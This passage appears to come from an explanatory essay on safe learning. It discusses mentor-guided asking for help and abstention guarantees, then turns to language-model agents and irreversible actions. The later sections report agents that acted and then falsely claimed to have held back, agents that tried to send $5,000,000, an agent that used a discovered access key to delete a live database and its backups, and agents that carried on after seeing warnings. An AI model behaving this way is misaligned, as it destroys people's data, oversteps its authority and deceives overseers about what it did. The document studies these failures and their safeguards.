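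Help is enough when the mentor's behaviour has a pattern that the learner could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm. The learner has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must not be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes at 20 metres but not at 10. The mentors in the proof can follow any combination of 10,000 coin tosses, and the number of sections grows with T. If the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in places that an adversary chooses. (A stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, allows any inputs but excludes even the braking rules.)

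The algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner gives each policy in the class a weight, using a finite approximation if the class is infinite.
2. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of policies that disagree with the answer.
3. In the other rounds, it picks a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes.
4. It takes the action if its record contains a similar enough input for which the mentor chose the same action. Otherwise, it asks.

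The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. For inputs with n features, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so it shows only how the limits on both change with n over a million rounds.

| Features (n) | Regret | Share of rounds with a question |
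|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 37% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With ten features, the guarantee is too weak to be much use, even though the theorem says that both figures eventually go to zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to learners whose actions affect their later states and who must also earn rewards. Plaut and colleagues proved that such a learner's average loss per step, compared with a mentor that started in the same place, shrinks to zero while its questions become rare. Because the comparison goes back to the start, a learner that falls into a trap counts as a failure. Kosoy's result uses an equally strict standard but covers only a finite number of states, so the learner could eventually ask about all of them. The newer result allows for a learner that never sees exactly the same state twice.

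### Abstaining in unfamiliar cases

There may be no mentor, or too many machines for each to have one. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that can't ask anyone but can always abstain for a reward of 0. If it commits instead, it follows a policy it already has, and its reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on one familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. When the learner abstains, it learns nothing about what would have happened if it had committed.

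Many learning algorithms optimistically treat an untried option as good until they have evidence against it. This can be disastrous when losses have no limit. Suppose the first input is at distance 1 with probability 1/2, distance 2 with probability 1/4, distance 4 with probability 1/8 and so on, and committing at distance d gives a payoff of 1 − d. The possible distances contribute 0, 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on to the expected loss. These contributions approach 1/2, so their sum is infinite. A learner that always commits on the first step therefore has an infinite expected loss, whatever it does later.

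Caution doesn't help if every input is far from the learner's experience. Suppose the learner has 1,000 decisions to make, all at distance 1,000 from that experience. In one world, committing always gives 1, and in another it gives −999. Never trying forgoes 1,000 in the first world, and a single trial loses 999 in the second. The learner has no nearby cases to learn from, so it faces the two-door problem again.

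Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a boundary at distance ln T from the familiar input (about 13.8 for a million decisions) and always abstains beyond it. It divides the region inside into small cells and averages the results in each. It commits in a cell until even the most favourable estimate of the reward there is negative, and then abstains in that cell for good. This optimism is tolerable inside the boundary because, with L = 1, no decision there loses much more than 14 units, which is small over a million decisions.

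For any fixed distribution of inputs, the average regret goes to zero. But with n features, total regret over T rounds can grow roughly as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), which is T^(11/12) for ten features. The learner also misses any rewards beyond the boundary.

The result applies to losses the learner can eventually make up for. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is permanently catastrophic, because any loss becomes small over a long enough future. That is why the boundary can move outwards as T grows. A learner that can die has reason to take less risk when its possible future is longer, because it has more to lose.

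### What the mentor knows

Most guarantees for learners with mentors compare the learner's performance with the mentor's, and the mentor may not be safe. A learner that exactly copies a reckless mentor has no regret, but it is as likely as the mentor to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor is available.

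The mentor also had to learn about dangers somehow, possibly from other people's accidents, so it can't warn of a danger that is new to everyone. Before cane toads reached Kakadu, even the most experienced quoll couldn't have warned others about them.

Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid a very dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't recognise the danger. A learner that copied such a mentor would avoid those actions too, but one that relied on the mentor to veto bad actions would get no warning. However, Mentee can outdo its mentor only by acting differently, and it may then take the dangerous actions that the mentor never tried.

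### Dangers that look familiar

Like other methods that assume smoothness, the similarity check would fail on Ashby's relay and spring. If the mentor has approved an action at 29.9 degrees, the learner will take it at 30 degrees without asking. Local generalization assumes that such cases don't occur.

Plaut and colleagues note that the features used to measure similarity can be anything, not just physical position. If the features included the relay's state, the learner could treat 29.9 and 30 degrees as very different and ask for help. But somebody would have to know that the relay mattered, or a general monitor for unusual inputs would have to detect it.

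Software agents can face the same problem, since a command that is harmless on a test database may be ruinous on a live one, and an agent that is sure it is working on a test copy has no reason to ask before running it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

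### Late help and dangerous inaction

In these models, the environment does not change while the learner waits for an answer. In reality, the answer has to arrive in time, like one of Ashby's trials. If a human pilot needs five seconds to respond, an autopilot has to request help at least five seconds before the crash, so it needs a sign of danger before then.

Abstaining works only if there is a safe way to do nothing, and a surgical robot can't safely stop halfway through an operation. If doing nothing carries a 2 per cent risk of death and acting carries a 1 per cent risk, a learner that declines to act doubles the risk.

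An agent may also lose the chance to stop safely partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. The agent can check for seats and stop safely before cancelling. If it cancels first and then finds no window seat, stopping leaves the traveller without a flight.

### Software agents and irreversible actions

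Liu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents refrain from acting when they should. These agents use software tools for tasks such as sending email, moving money and deleting files. The test has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair and refuse or ask for help on the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

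Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, the agents correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1 per cent of those where they should abstain. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only involved getting information. They did best when a necessary tool was missing, which makes it hard to continue, and worst when two sources of information conflicted.

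In tasks where the reason to stop came up during the work, 74 per cent of failures happened after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output. Unlike the homeostat, these agents had a warning and carried on. This also weakens the case for leaving an agent to decide when to ask for help, since the theorems assume that the learner reliably follows its rule for asking.

The agent acted and then claimed to have held back in 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of the tasks where it should have abstained. In another case, three models tried to send $5,000,000, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them. Liu and colleagues ran each task once per model and used another language model to judge the replies, so small differences between models mean little, but the large gap between acting and abstaining is more convincing.

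Newer models may do better. OpenAI reports in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But Liu and colleagues found that models that get better at completing tasks don't reliably get better at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting and worse at abstaining.

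Users can also teach an agent to stop asking. *The Memory Trap* (2026), a study of how agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions, begins with an agent that asks before permanently deleting a to-do file. The user tells it to go ahead without asking, and it saves a note that this user prefers it to act without confirmation. A later task is to cancel an appointment that looks like a duplicate. Cancelling releases the slot immediately, but the agent could compare the two records first. Local generalisation doesn't justify applying the note here, because the user's answer was about a to-do file, which is a very different case.

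In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) names the company as PocketOS and reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted both the database and its backups. A person watching would have had almost no chance to stop it, so the agent should have asked before the first deletion.

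Designers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by putting a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Liu and colleagues describe one, proposed by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, that blocks an action if the instructions are incomplete, the facts are unchecked or the agent lacks authority. The agent then has to ask for clarification, check the facts or hand over the task. By the smoke detector principle, a one-minute approval that prevents a mistake that would lose 1,000 hours of work is worth requiring whenever the chance of the mistake is above 1 in 60,000. Such a checkpoint could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if its designers had recognised that the agent's command would delete data.
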